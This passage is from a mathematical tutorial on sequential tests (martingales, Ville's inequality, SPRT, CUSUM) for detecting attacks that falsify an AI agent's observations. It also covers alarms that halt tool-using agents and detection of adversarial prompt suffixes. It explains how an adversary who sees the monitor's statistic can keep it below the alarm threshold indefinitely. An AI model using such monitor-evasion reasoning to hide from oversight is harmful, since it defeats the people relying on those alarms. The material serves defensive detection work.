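The victim chose $a_{t-1}$ in response to earlier observations, possibly at random. But the result above is the same for every action, so averaging over the policy $\pi$ changes nothing:

$$\mathbb E_0[L_t\mid h_{t-1}]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h_{t-1})\,L_{t-1}=L_{t-1}.$$

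The first reading works the same way, with an expected ratio of 1. The argument doesn't require the readings to be independent or the environment to behave the same way all day. Kurečka and colleagues likewise allow the next observation to depend on the whole history.

In a clean run of the door sensor, the expected factor per step is $0.1\times3+0.9\times\tfrac79=1$, but the logarithm of the ratio falls by 0.116 per step on average. A clean run of 100 steps with the expected ten flips ends with a ratio of about 0.000009, while a few runs with many flips end with ratios large enough to keep the average ratio at 1.

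If the attack can produce readings that are impossible in a clean run, the sum leaves them out and is less than one. The ratio is then a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is at most its current value. When the door is locked, a clean run has no flips, and the ratio is multiplied by 0.7 at every step.

The proof also allows the victim to revise $p_1$, its model of the attack, during the run, as *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) notes, provided that it fixes $p_1$ for each reading before that reading arrives. If it chose $p_1$ after seeing the reading, it could always give that reading probability one. The ratio would then grow by a factor of 10 after a flip and 10/9 otherwise, so it would exceed 100 within 44 steps of any clean run.

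### Optional stopping

A martingale that starts at 1 has an average of 1 at any fixed step. The optional stopping theorem, usually credited to Joseph Doob, extends this to steps that the victim chooses as it goes along. If $L$ is never negative, is a martingale or supermartingale in clean runs and starts at 1, then

$$\mathbb E_0[L_\tau]\le 1$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ of the same filtration. In runs that never stop, $L_\tau$ stands for the limit of the ratio, which exists with probability one.

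To see why, we freeze the ratio at its value when the victim stops and track its average over all clean runs. Between steps $t-1$ and $t$, the frozen ratio stays the same in runs that have already stopped. In the others, it is multiplied by a factor whose average is at most 1. Because $\tau$ is a stopping time, the victim's record at step $t-1$ determines whether a run has already stopped, so the average can't rise. It therefore stays at or below 1 at every step, and Fatou's lemma, a standard limit argument for nonnegative quantities, extends the bound to $\tau$ itself.

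The theorem usually comes with extra conditions, such as an upper limit on $\tau$. Ramdas and Wang point out that a nonnegative process needs none. In the classic example of failure without nonnegativity, a gambler doubles the stake on a fair coin after every loss and quits at the first win. The gambler always ends up one unit ahead, although every bet is fair, because the strategy allows unlimited debt. A likelihood ratio is never negative, so it cannot fail in this way.

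The average ratio at stopping can be well below 1. For example, if the victim stops as soon as the ratio drops below one half, every clean door run eventually stops, and the average ratio at stopping is less than one half.

The theorem no longer holds if the victim can look back and choose an earlier value after seeing later ones. Suppose that after one step the victim may report the higher of the starting value, 1, and the new ratio. In a clean run the average report is $0.1\times3+0.9\times1=1.2$. If the victim reports the highest value from a longer run, the average can grow without limit as the run gets longer.

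### Ville's inequality and the alarm threshold

Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the ratio reaches some threshold $c$. Every clean run that raises an alarm has $L_\tau\ge c$, and the other runs contribute at least zero to the average. Optional stopping then gives

$$1\;\ge\;\mathbb E_0[L_\tau]\;\ge\;c\,P_0(\tau<\infty),$$

and dividing by $c$ gives

$$P_0(L_t\ge c\ \text{ for some } t)\;\le\;\frac1c.$$

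This is Ville's inequality, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces to Jean Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939. Setting $c=1/\alpha$ gives a test in which the victim raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. With a threshold of 100, the victim raises an alarm in at most 1% of clean runs, however long they last and however often it checks.

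*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses this kind of alarm for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. The system can check the alarm after each retrieval or tool call, and when it goes off, the system can stop the agent, pass the case to a human or make the agent retrieve again. The statistic measures how far the agent's risk exceeds an acceptable level instead of comparing two models of its observations, but the threshold works the same way.

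The inequality gives an upper bound, and for the door sensor we can calculate how loose it can be. The clean probability of any run that ends in an alarm is its probability under attack divided by $L_\tau$. Under the fabricating attack the ratio always reaches the threshold eventually, so the false-alarm probability equals the average of $1/L_\tau$ over attacked runs. The ratio is below 100 before the last flip, which at most triples it, so $L_\tau$ lies between 100 and 300 and the false-alarm probability lies between 0.33% and 1%.

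Statisticians differ on how much this slack matters. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) considers the inequality quite tight in practice, whereas *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calls $1/\alpha$ a potentially crude threshold and derives lower ones. The slack is small when each reading adds little evidence and the run is long. The threshold can be lowered further if the victim commits to a final step in advance, but the error guarantee may then fail if it keeps monitoring past that step. For an agent with no planned end, $1/\alpha$ is the safer choice.

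A stricter threshold delays detection only modestly. Cutting $\alpha$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the evidence required by $\ln10\approx2.3$ nats, which takes about 15 more steps on average against the fabricating attacker. Wald's sequential test adds a second, lower threshold at which the victim accepts that there is no attack.

The bound $\alpha$ limits the probability that a run without an attack raises an alarm, not the probability that a given alarm is false. If one run in a thousand is under attack and the victim detects every attack, a false-alarm probability of 1% still produces about ten false alarms for each real one.

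### When the clean model is not exactly known

Suppose the victim no longer has a single clean model and knows only that the door's clean flip rate is between 0.05 and 0.15. It can compute a likelihood ratio against each possible rate and use the smallest as its evidence. Whichever rate is true, the smallest ratio is no larger than the ratio against that rate, so its average at any stopping time is at most 1.

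The smallest ratio is an example of an e-process: a nonnegative quantity $E_t$, computed from the record, with

$$\mathbb E_0[E_\tau]\le1\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau,$$

under every clean model the victim considers possible. Ville's inequality holds for any e-process, so the threshold of $1/\alpha$ carries over. Ignorance has a cost, though. Three flips in ten steps gave a likelihood ratio of 4.6 when the clean rate was known to be 0.1, but the e-process is only 2.1.

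In this example, the victim can do at least as well with a simpler statistic, the ratio against 0.15 alone, which is the permitted rate closest to the attacker's 0.3. This ratio doubles after a flip and is multiplied by 0.82 otherwise, so its expected factor is at most one for every clean rate up to 0.15. Kurečka and colleagues generalise this ratio to a bet against the clean model. The bet's payoff may depend on the next observation, but it can't exceed the stake on average under any distribution the model permits. In the models they study, the next-step distributions permitted after each history form a convex set with finitely many corners, and the environment chooses from each set independently. They show that for every valid monitor of such a model, some sequence of bets raises the alarm at least as early on every trajectory.

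Other sets of clean models need the general definition. Choe and Ramdas (2024) note in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that, for some of these sets, every supermartingale test is useless but a useful e-process exists. The definition covers every valid test, because Ramdas and Wang show that any alarm with a whole-run error bound of $\alpha$ corresponds to an e-process that equals 0 until the alarm and $1/\alpha$ from then on.

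E-processes also let the victim change its test partway through. Suppose the evidence from the door sensor reaches 8, suspicious but far short of 100, and the victim decides to switch on a camera. It can start a new e-process at 1 for the later readings and multiply the two. Ramdas and Wang prove that the product is still an e-process, even though the victim switched because of what it had seen.

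### What the victim and the attacker know

The attacker has a filtration of its own. In the worst case that researchers usually assume, it differs from the victim's as follows.

| Information | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| True state of the environment | only through the observations it receives | yes |
| Observations shown and actions taken | yes | yes |
| Current value of the likelihood ratio | yes | yes, if it knows the test |
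| Victim's private random draws | yes | only through the actions they affect |
| Step at which the attack begins | no | yes, because it chooses the step |

The victim and the attacker each know something the other doesn't. The martingale proof still holds if the victim uses private random numbers to choose its actions or decide when to stop. As long as these numbers are independent of the environment, they don't help predict the next clean reading, so the expected ratio stays the same.

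Information that helps predict the next reading can push the average ratio above its bound. For example, suppose an observer can see the door itself one step ahead and ends a clean run immediately unless the next reading will be a flip. The average ratio when the run ends is again 1.2, although nobody has altered any readings.

Choe and Ramdas measured the same effect in a test of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random. The test converts the data into a series of scores, and its guarantee covers only stopping rules based on those scores. When they instead stopped at the first run of five zeros in the raw data, the average evidence over 10,000 random sequences was 1.39.

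The false-alarm bound still holds in these cases because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the ratio *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$, regardless of who chooses when to look or what they know. Choe and Ramdas prove more generally that a fixed bound on the probability of a false alarm carries over to stopping rules that use more information, whereas a bound on an average need not. An operator with extra information can therefore rely on the alarm, but should be wary of a reported value of, say, 30 if someone else chose when to report it. Choe and Ramdas correct such values by shrinking them. One of their formulas takes the square root of the highest value so far and subtracts one, which turns a peak of 100 into 9.

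An attacker who watches the ratio without altering the observations therefore cannot push the false-alarm probability above $\alpha$. An alarm is no longer false once the attacker alters the observations, but the attacker can trigger it on purpose to interrupt the victim's work, and Ville's inequality does not protect against that.

Guarantees about detection delay are weaker, because they depend on how the attacker behaves. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* bounds the expected time to an alarm by the largest possible increment plus the logarithm of the threshold, all divided by the information rate. For the fabricating attacker and a threshold of 100, this formula gives about 37 steps. But the result assumes the deviation follows a fixed rule throughout.

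An attacker who sees the ratio can avoid the alarm by fabricating flips freely while the ratio is below 33 and showing none while it is higher, so that the ratio never reaches 100. Keeping the ratio below 100 forever limits the attacker to flips in at most 18.6% of steps in the long run, compared with the 30% it would otherwise show. A test designed for a flip rate of 18.6% would gain about 0.034 nats per step against this attacker and eventually catch it, unless the attacker could see that statistic too. Monitoring can still limit the damage when the attacker sees the monitor's rule and current value. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* reports an experiment in which such a monitor reduced safety violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, though partly by halting some of the tasks.

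In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) identify a case in which the delay can still be bounded. Their attacker sees every past observation and chooses the distribution of each new one from a fixed set that shares no distribution with the clean set. The evidence then grows by at least a fixed amount per step on average, whatever the attacker chooses. For example, if the door attacker had to produce a flip with probability at least 0.3 at every step, the average increment would be at least 0.154 nats. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can imitate the clean environment whenever it likes.

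## Wald's sequential test for an attack present from the start

Suppose the victim knows that its sensor is either sound for the whole run or under attack from the first reading, and must find out which. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a two-threshold procedure for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

### The procedure and its error rates

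The victim chooses two positive numbers, $u$ and $\ell$, and then works as follows.

1. Start the log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ at zero.
2. Take the next observation and add its increment to $\Lambda$.
3. If $\Lambda\ge u$, stop and raise the alarm.
4. If $\Lambda\le-\ell$, stop and declare the sensor clean.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Let $\alpha'$ be the probability of a false alarm and $\beta'$ the probability that the victim declares an attacked sensor clean. Any record that ends in an alarm is at least $e^u$ times as probable under attack as in a clean run. Adding up the probabilities of all such records gives $1-\beta'$ under attack and $\alpha'$ in clean runs, so $1-\beta'\ge e^u\alpha'$. The same argument for records that end in a clean verdict gives the second of these bounds:

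$$\alpha'\le(1-\beta')\,e^{-u},\qquad \beta'\le(1-\alpha')\,e^{-\ell}.$$

If the total always landed exactly on a threshold, both bounds would be equalities. Wald solved the equalities for the thresholds that give the desired error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$u=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

For 1% false alarms and 1% misses, both are $\ln 99\approx4.6$.

These thresholds are approximate. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that they keep the sum of the two error rates from exceeding $\alpha+\beta$, but one of the rates can still exceed its target. The false-alarm rate is only guaranteed to stay below $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, which is 1.01% when both targets are 1%, and 6.25% when the targets are 5% false alarms and 20% misses. Setting $u=\ln(1/\alpha)$ and $\ell=\ln(1/\beta)$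 keeps both rates within their targets, and for the door sensor it only moves the thresholds from 4.595 to 4.605.

### How long the test takes

The expected number of steps follows from Wald's identity. If the increments $z_1,z_2,\dots$ are independent with the same distribution and a finite mean, and the stopping time $\tau$ has a finite expectation, then

$$\mathbb E[\Lambda_\tau]=\mathbb E[\tau]\;\mathbb E[z_1].$$

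To prove it, we can write $\Lambda_\tau$ as the sum of $z_t$ over every step $t$ that the test reaches. Whether the test reaches step $t$ depends only on the first $t-1$ increments, so this event is independent of $z_t$. Each step therefore contributes $\mathbb E[z_1]$ times the probability of reaching it to $\mathbb E[\Lambda_\tau]$, and those probabilities sum to $\mathbb E[\tau]$.

The expectation of $\tau$ is finite because a long enough run of observations favoring one hypothesis always ends the test. For the door sensor, nine flips in a row carry the total past the upper threshold from any point between the two thresholds. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) use this argument to show that the probability that the test is still undecided falls at least exponentially with time.

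Now take the attacker who fabricates door readings that flip 30% of the time instead of 10%. The readings themselves depend on one another, but the flips are independent, so the identity applies. If we ignore any excess over the thresholds, the total under attack ends at 4.6 with probability 0.99 and at $-4.6$ with probability 0.01, which averages 4.50. In clean runs the average is $-4.50$. Dividing by the drifts found earlier gives

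$$\mathbb E_1[\tau]\approx\frac{4.50}{0.154}\approx29,\qquad \mathbb E_0[\tau]\approx\frac{-4.50}{-0.116}\approx39.$$

A test with a fixed number of steps needs 83 steps to achieve the same two error rates. It has to be long enough for the ambiguous runs, so it uses more steps than it needs on the obvious ones. The sequential test's reduction in steps is typical. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (Fauß, Poor and Zoubir, 2018) credits Wald with showing that sequential tests can halve the average number of observations.

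The saving depends on one of the two models being right. If the attacker instead fabricates flips at 18.6%, the rate at which the drift is zero, the test takes at least 76 steps on average and chooses between the models almost at random. Fauß and colleagues trace a line of research to this weakness, beginning with Kiefer and Weiss's proposal to minimise the largest expected number of steps over all the distributions that might occur.

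### Overshoot

The total rarely lands exactly on a threshold. A flip adds 1.099, so the total can be between 4.6 and 5.7 at an alarm, and it can be as much as 0.25 below $-4.6$ at a clean verdict. This excess, called the overshoot, makes the test slower and its errors rarer than Wald's approximations predict.

| | Ignoring overshoot | Range allowing for overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps under attack | 29 | 29 to 37 |
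| Expected steps in a clean run | 39 | 39 to 41 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.33% to 1.01% |
| Miss rate | 1% | 0.78% to 1.01% |

The upper threshold suffers more because one flip is worth more than four readings without a flip.

Fischer and Ramdas recover part of the waste. Suppose the alarm threshold on the likelihood ratio is 100 and the ratio stands at 50. A flip would take it to 150, which is more than the alarm needs. The victim can instead count a flip as only a doubling, and lower the ratio less when there is no flip. To keep the false-alarm guarantee, the expected factor in a clean run must stay at one, so the factor $f$ for no flip solves $0.1\times2+0.9f=1$, which gives $f=8/9$ instead of $7/9$. If no flip comes, the ratio then falls to 44 instead of 39. In their simulations with Gaussian data, a one-sided test with this correction needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations, with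 the largest reductions for the strongest signals.

### Optimality, and what survives in a Markov environment

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's has a smaller expected number of observations, either under attack or in clean runs. A victim that is willing to wait longer in clean runs therefore still cannot detect attacks sooner on average than the SPRT does at the same error rates.

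The theorem requires observations that are independent and identically distributed under each model. It also compares the SPRT only with tests whose error rates are no higher than the SPRT's actual rates. With Wald's approximate thresholds, the door test's false-alarm rate may be well below the permitted 1%, so a test with a rate of exactly 1% could be faster.

An agent's observations are seldom independent. The error bounds survive this completely, because their proof only compares the probabilities of whole records. Wald's identity survives in a weaker form. If $D_t$ is the KL divergence of the attacked model from the clean one at step $t$, given everything recorded so far, then

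$$\mathbb E_1[\Lambda_\tau]=\mathbb E_1\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}D_t\Big].$$

When the thresholds are high and the environment settles into a steady pattern, the sum grows at the information rate $I$, and the expected time to an alarm is roughly $u/I$. A robot that passes the door only once in every ten steps, and collects no evidence elsewhere, needs about 290 steps instead of 29. If it never passes the door, the sum stays at zero and the test never ends.

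The optimality theorem does not hold in a Markov environment. With independent data, how the test is likely to proceed depends only on the current total, but here it also depends on where the agent is. A robot about to pass the door should wait for the evidence there before deciding, while one that has left the building for good gains nothing by waiting. The best thresholds therefore vary with the state. Fauß and colleagues derive optimal tests for such processes, but note that these can be computed only when the state is low-dimensional.

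### The version that never declares the channel clean

If the victim removes the lower threshold and sets $u=\ln(1/\alpha)$, the SPRT becomes the alarm rule derived earlier from Ville's inequality. Under attack this test stops with probability one, so statisticians call it a test of power one. Fischer and Ramdas quote the result that, for independent data, no test with as low a false-alarm probability has a shorter expected time to an alarm under attack.

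For the door sensor, the one-sided test takes between 30 and 37 steps to detect the attack, about as many as the two-sided test. However, it can't conclude that there is no attack, so it keeps running until it raises an alarm. In a clinical trial that would be expensive, because every further patient costs money. A deployed agent takes in observations anyway, and scoring them usually takes little computation.

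A clean verdict can also do harm because it ends the monitoring. The two-sided test stops after about 39 steps in a clean run, so it will nearly always miss an attacker who waits until step 100. The verdict also covers only the attack that the victim modelled. The two-sided test makes sense when the victim must make a decision at a definite moment, such as whether to rely on a newly installed sensor, and can start a fresh test later.

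The one-sided test keeps running, but it is slow to detect a late attack. After 100 clean steps, the total is about $-11.6$. An attack that starts then must raise it by 16.2 nats, which takes about 106 steps instead of 30. CUSUM prevents this deficit by not letting the total fall below zero.

### An attacker who chooses among several laws

So far the victim has known the single law that attacked observations follow. Suppose instead that the victim knows only a set $\mathcal P_1$ of laws that an attacked observation may follow and a set $\mathcal P_0$ of laws that a clean one may follow.

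*Adversarially robust sequential hypothesis testing* (Cao, Zhang and Zou, 2022) studies a game in which an adversary picks one law from each set at the outset and keeps to it. In one example, each observation is a zero or a one, and the probability of a one lies between 0.2 and 0.3 under the first hypothesis and between 0.5 and 0.6 under the second. If every choice carries the same penalty for the adversary, it picks the two nearest values, 0.3 and 0.5, and the defender's best reply is the SPRT for that pair. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, at least in the limit of very small error rates. Such a pair of laws is called least favourable.

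An attacker with other aims may accept a greater risk of detection. In another example, the attacker alters each reading with some probability and incurs a larger penalty the more readings it leaves unaltered. It does best by altering 93% of the readings.

Modak and colleagues instead let the adversary change its distribution at every step in response to the past. They build on *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013), which solved the problem for tests of fixed length. Both papers require each set of distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Brandão and colleagues show why with an adversary who has two coins, one that lands heads one third of the time and another that lands heads two thirds of the time. If the adversary picks between them with equal probability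 before each toss, the results look exactly like those of a fair coin. Similarly, an attacker on the door sensor who can produce flip rates of only 2% and 30% can reproduce the clean rate of 10% by choosing the higher rate with probability 2/7 at each step.

### Why the closest pair is enough

The modified test scores the observations with the pair of laws that is hardest to tell apart,

$$(p_0^*,p_1^*)=\arg\min_{p_0\in\mathcal P_0,\;p_1\in\mathcal P_1}D(p_1\,\|\,p_0),$$

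and adds up $\ln\big(p_1^*(o_t)/p_0^*(o_t)\big)$ whatever the adversary is really doing. For this to work, the total must rise under every attack in the set, and the false-alarm bound must hold for every clean law.

The first property comes from the Pythagorean inequality for KL divergence. In ordinary geometry, let $B$ be the point of a convex set nearest to a point $C$ outside it, and let $A$ be any other point of the set. The angle at $B$ is then at least a right angle, so the squared distance from $A$ to $C$ is at least the sum of the squared distances from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance here. For every attacked law $q$ in $\mathcal P_1$,

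$$D(q\,\|\,p_0^*)\;\ge\;D(q\,\|\,p_1^*)+D(p_1^*\,\|\,p_0^*).$$

Moving the middle term to the left turns the left side into the expected increment when the adversary uses $q$:

$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{p_1^*(x)}{p_0^*(x)}\;\ge\;D(p_1^*\,\|\,p_0^*).$$

However the adversary adapts, it cannot push the expected increment below this value.

For false alarms, Brandão and colleagues use the fact that $p_0^*$ is also a minimiser. Shifting it slightly towards another clean law $p$ cannot reduce the divergence, and taking the derivative of the divergence along that shift gives

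$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p_1^*(x)}{p_0^*(x)}\le1\qquad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal P_0.$$

The likelihood ratio of the closest pair is therefore a supermartingale in clean runs, even if the clean distribution also changes from step to step, so the usual threshold is valid.

Deciding that there is no attack requires a second total, because KL divergence is not symmetric and the pair that minimises $D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$ may differ from the pair used for the first total. Modak and colleagues compute both totals in parallel and stop when either reaches its threshold. If the two pairs are the same, the second total is the first with its sign reversed, and the procedure is the ordinary SPRT.

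The pairs coincide for the door sensor. If the clean flip rate can be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 and the attacked rate anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the closest pair is 0.15 and 0.3. The divergence of the attacked distribution from the clean one is then 0.072 nats per step, and the reverse divergence is 0.061. With thresholds of $\ln100$, both error rates stay at or below 1%. The expected time is at most 74 steps under attack and 79 in clean runs, whatever rates in these ranges the adversary chooses at each step. That is roughly twice as long as when the victim knew both rates.

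### The region of error exponents

An error exponent measures how much accuracy a test buys per step. Let $E_0$ be the logarithm of one over the false-alarm probability, divided by the expected length of a clean run, and let $E_1$ be the corresponding figure for misses and attacked runs, all in the worst case over the adversary's strategies. Write $D_1$ for the smallest value of $D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$ over the two sets and $D_0$ for the smallest value of $D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$. Modak and colleagues prove that, as the tests grow longer, the pairs a victim can achieve are those with

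$$E_0E_1\le D_0D_1.$$

With an alarm threshold of $u$, the false-alarm probability is about $e^{-u}$, and an attacked run lasts about $u/D_1$ steps. With a clean threshold of $\ell$, the miss probability is about $e^{-\ell}$, and a clean run lasts about $\ell/D_0$ steps. So $E_0=(u/\ell)D_0$ and $E_1=(\ell/u)D_1$. Raising $u$ alone increases $E_0$ and decreases $E_1$ by the same factor, so their product stays at $D_0D_1$.

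They also consider a victim that must nearly always decide within $n$ steps. Its false-alarm probability can fall like $e^{-D_1n}$ while its miss probability falls like $e^{-D_0n}$. For the door sensor, these exponents are 0.072 and 0.061. In a test of exactly $n$ steps, raising one exponent lowers the other, and when the two are equal, the formula of Brandão and colleagues gives only 0.017 for each. The sequential test does better because a small share of its runs can go past the deadline.

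### How well the assumptions fit attacks on observations

Modak and colleagues assume that any observation possible under one law is possible under all the others, which keeps the increments bounded for the proofs. This assumption fails in deterministic environments and when an attacker always reports "closed", but readings that no clean law allows only make an attack easier to detect.

Their two sets are also fixed, but the distributions of an agent's next observation depend on its state and last action. The victim can find a closest pair for each state and action separately. Both inequalities then hold at every step, so the false-alarm bound still holds, and the total rises under attack by at least the smallest of the divergences. This test may not be the best possible, since Fauß and colleagues find that the exact least favourable distributions depend on the data seen so far, even when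 the observations would otherwise be independent.

The requirement that the sets have no law in common is much harder to meet. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) stresses that the adversary in this theory chooses the law of the next observation but not its outcome. An attacker on an agent's observations, however, usually sees the genuine reading and chooses what to show instead. If the attacker can show anything, $\mathcal P_1$ contains every possible law, including the clean ones.

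Limiting the size of the changes doesn't help. Jin and Lai, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, study an attacker who sees a sample and can change it by at most a fixed amount. The distributions this attacker can produce form a convex set, which includes the clean distribution because the attacker may leave the sample alone. The smallest divergence between the clean distribution and this set is therefore zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

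The victim can separate the sets by including only strong attacks in the attack set, as the door example did with flip rates of at least 0.3. The guarantee then covers an attacker who has to distort the readings that much at every step, for instance because the harm depends on keeping the victim deceived throughout. It doesn't cover an attacker who alternates between a flip rate of 0.3 and the clean rate of 0.1 from one step to the next. Against this attacker, the total for the closest pair falls by about 0.017 per step on average, and in most runs the alarm never goes off.

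## Change detection for an attack that starts at an unknown time

The one-sided test takes longer to detect an attack the longer the victim has run without one. For the door sensor, each step before the attack adds about three quarters of a step to the detection delay. With an alarm threshold of $\ln 100$, an attack that starts after 10,000 steps goes undetected for about 7,600 more.

The test compares an attack that began at the first reading with no attack, so neither hypothesis covers an attack that starts later. A long run of clean readings is strong evidence against an attack that began at the first reading, but it is no evidence against one that begins now. Change detection instead treats the change time, the step at which the attack begins, as unknown.

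### CUSUM

Suppose that the attack began at step $k$. The readings before $k$ are equally probable with and without this attack, so they cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the increments $z_i$ from step $k$ onwards. The victim doesn't know $k$, so it uses whichever start gives the largest sum:

$$W_n=\max_{1\le k\le n+1}\;\sum_{i=k}^{n}z_i=\Lambda_n-\min_{0\le j\le n}\Lambda_j .$$

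The case $k=n+1$ stands for an attack that has not started yet. Its sum is empty and equals zero, so $W_n$ is never negative. The second form is the running total minus its lowest value so far.

The victim does not have to compare all the starts again after each reading. A new reading adds the same increment $z_n$ to every sum already in the comparison, so the best of them stays the best. The only new candidate is the empty sum. Therefore

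$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+z_n),\qquad W_0=0,$$

and the victim raises the alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. This is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, Page's six-page paper contained neither the likelihood-ratio interpretation nor any proof that the rule is optimal.

The table shows CUSUM applied to a record from the door sensor. The attacker takes over at step 9. The threshold is 3.5, set low to keep the example short.

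| Step | Reading | Increment | Running total $\Lambda_n$ | CUSUM $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no flip | −0.251 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | no flip | −0.251 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | flip | 1.099 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 4 | no flip | −0.251 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 5 | no flip | −0.251 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 6 | no flip | −0.251 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| 7 | no flip | −0.251 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| 8 | no flip | −0.251 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 9 (attack begins) | flip | 1.099 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
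| 10 | no flip | −0.251 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 11 | flip | 1.099 | 1.29 | 1.95 |
| 12 | no flip | −0.251 | 1.03 | 1.69 |
| 13 | flip | 1.099 | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| 14 | flip | 1.099 | 3.23 | 3.89 (alarm) |

The genuine flip at step 3 raises the CUSUM statistic, and five readings without a flip bring it back to zero. CUSUM raises the alarm at step 14, when the running total is still below 3.5. The difference is small here because only eight clean steps came before the attack. After 10,000 clean steps, the running total would be around −1,160, while the CUSUM statistic would still be at or near zero.

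CUSUM also estimates when the attack began, because the start that best fits the readings is the step after the last reset. In the table this correctly gives step 9. The estimate would have been late if step 9 had shown no flip, as happens in seven of ten attacked readings. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the last reset to find where an adversarial suffix begins in a language model's prompt. The increments there measure the model's uncertainty about each token instead of comparing two likelihoods, so the threshold has to be tuned on examples.

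### The Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev rules

CUSUM keeps only the most favourable start. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$R_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{n}z_i\Big)=(1+R_{n-1})\,e^{z_n},\qquad R_0=0.$$

On the same record, $R_n$ is 7.1 after the genuine flip, falls to 4.5 by step 8 and reaches 328 at step 14, when CUSUM's largest single ratio is $e^{3.89}\approx49$.

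This sum gives a simple bound on false alarms. In a clean run, the expected value of $e^{z_n}$ given the past is one (or less, if the attack can produce readings that a clean run cannot), so the expected value of $R_n$ rises by at most one per step. By optional stopping, the expected value of $R$ at the alarm is then at most the expected number of steps. Since $R$ must reach the threshold $\gamma$ to raise the alarm, the mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$. CUSUM uses the log of the largest term in the sum, which can't exceed the log of the whole sum, so CUSUM with threshold $\ln\gamma$ never raises the alarm earlier and has the same guarantee. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as any nonnegative process whose expected value at every stopping time in a clean run is at most the expected number of steps, and they build such processes for cases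 where the clean model is not fully known.

Albert Shiryaev's rule needs one more assumption, that the attack begins at each step with a known probability $\rho$ if it has not begun already. The victim can then compute the probability $p_n$ that an attack is under way. Before each reading it allows for a start at that step, and afterwards it applies Bayes' rule:

$$\tilde p_n=p_{n-1}+(1-p_{n-1})\rho,\qquad p_n=\frac{\tilde p_n e^{z_n}}{\tilde p_n e^{z_n}+1-\tilde p_n}.$$

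The victim raises the alarm when $p_n$ reaches $1-\alpha$. At most a share $\alpha$ of its alarms are then false. Operators usually want to know this bound, which Ville's inequality does not provide. However, $p_n$ depends on $\rho$. At step 14 of the record above, the probability of an attack is 78% if the victim expects one to start about once in a hundred steps, and 25% if it expects one in a thousand. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that a rescaled version of Shiryaev's statistic becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic when $\rho$ is set to zero.

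### Who picks the change time

A detector's delay depends on when the attack starts, so a single figure for its speed requires some assumption about the change time. Let $\mathbb E_k$ denote the average when the attack begins at step $k$, let $\mathbb E_0$ denote the average over clean runs as before, and let $\tau$ be the step of the alarm. There are three standard criteria:

$$J_S(\tau)=\mathbb E[\tau-K\mid\tau\ge K]\qquad\text{(Shiryaev)}$$

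$$J_P(\tau)=\sup_{k}\;\mathbb E_k[\tau-k\mid\tau\ge k]\qquad\text{(Pollak)}$$

$$J_L(\tau)=\sup_{k}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb E_k[(\tau-k)^+\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]\qquad\text{(Lorden)}$$

Shiryaev's criterion averages over a random change time $K$ with a known distribution. Pollak's uses the worst change time but averages over the clean records that could precede it. Lorden's uses both the worst change time and the worst clean record before it, ignoring only records of probability zero. The notation $(\tau-k)^+$ means that an alarm before the attack counts as zero delay.

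Lorden's criterion is exactly the worst average delay over all rules for deciding when to start the change, if those rules may use the record in any way. Without that assumption it can look needlessly pessimistic, since the worst possible record may be very rare. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, argues that the criteria differ mainly in what they assume about the cause of the change. In his model, whatever causes the change looks at the record after every step and decides, perhaps partly at random, whether to switch to the other distribution. This decision comes before the first altered reading, so the last clean step is a stopping time. Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria both assume that the decision ignores the record, but they differ in whether the victim knows the probability of a start at each step.

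The average delay is a weighted average of the delays for each pair of a change time and the record leading up to it. The attacker's rule for when to start sets the weights. An attacker who sees the record can put all the weight on the pair with the longest delay, which is the worst case for the victim.

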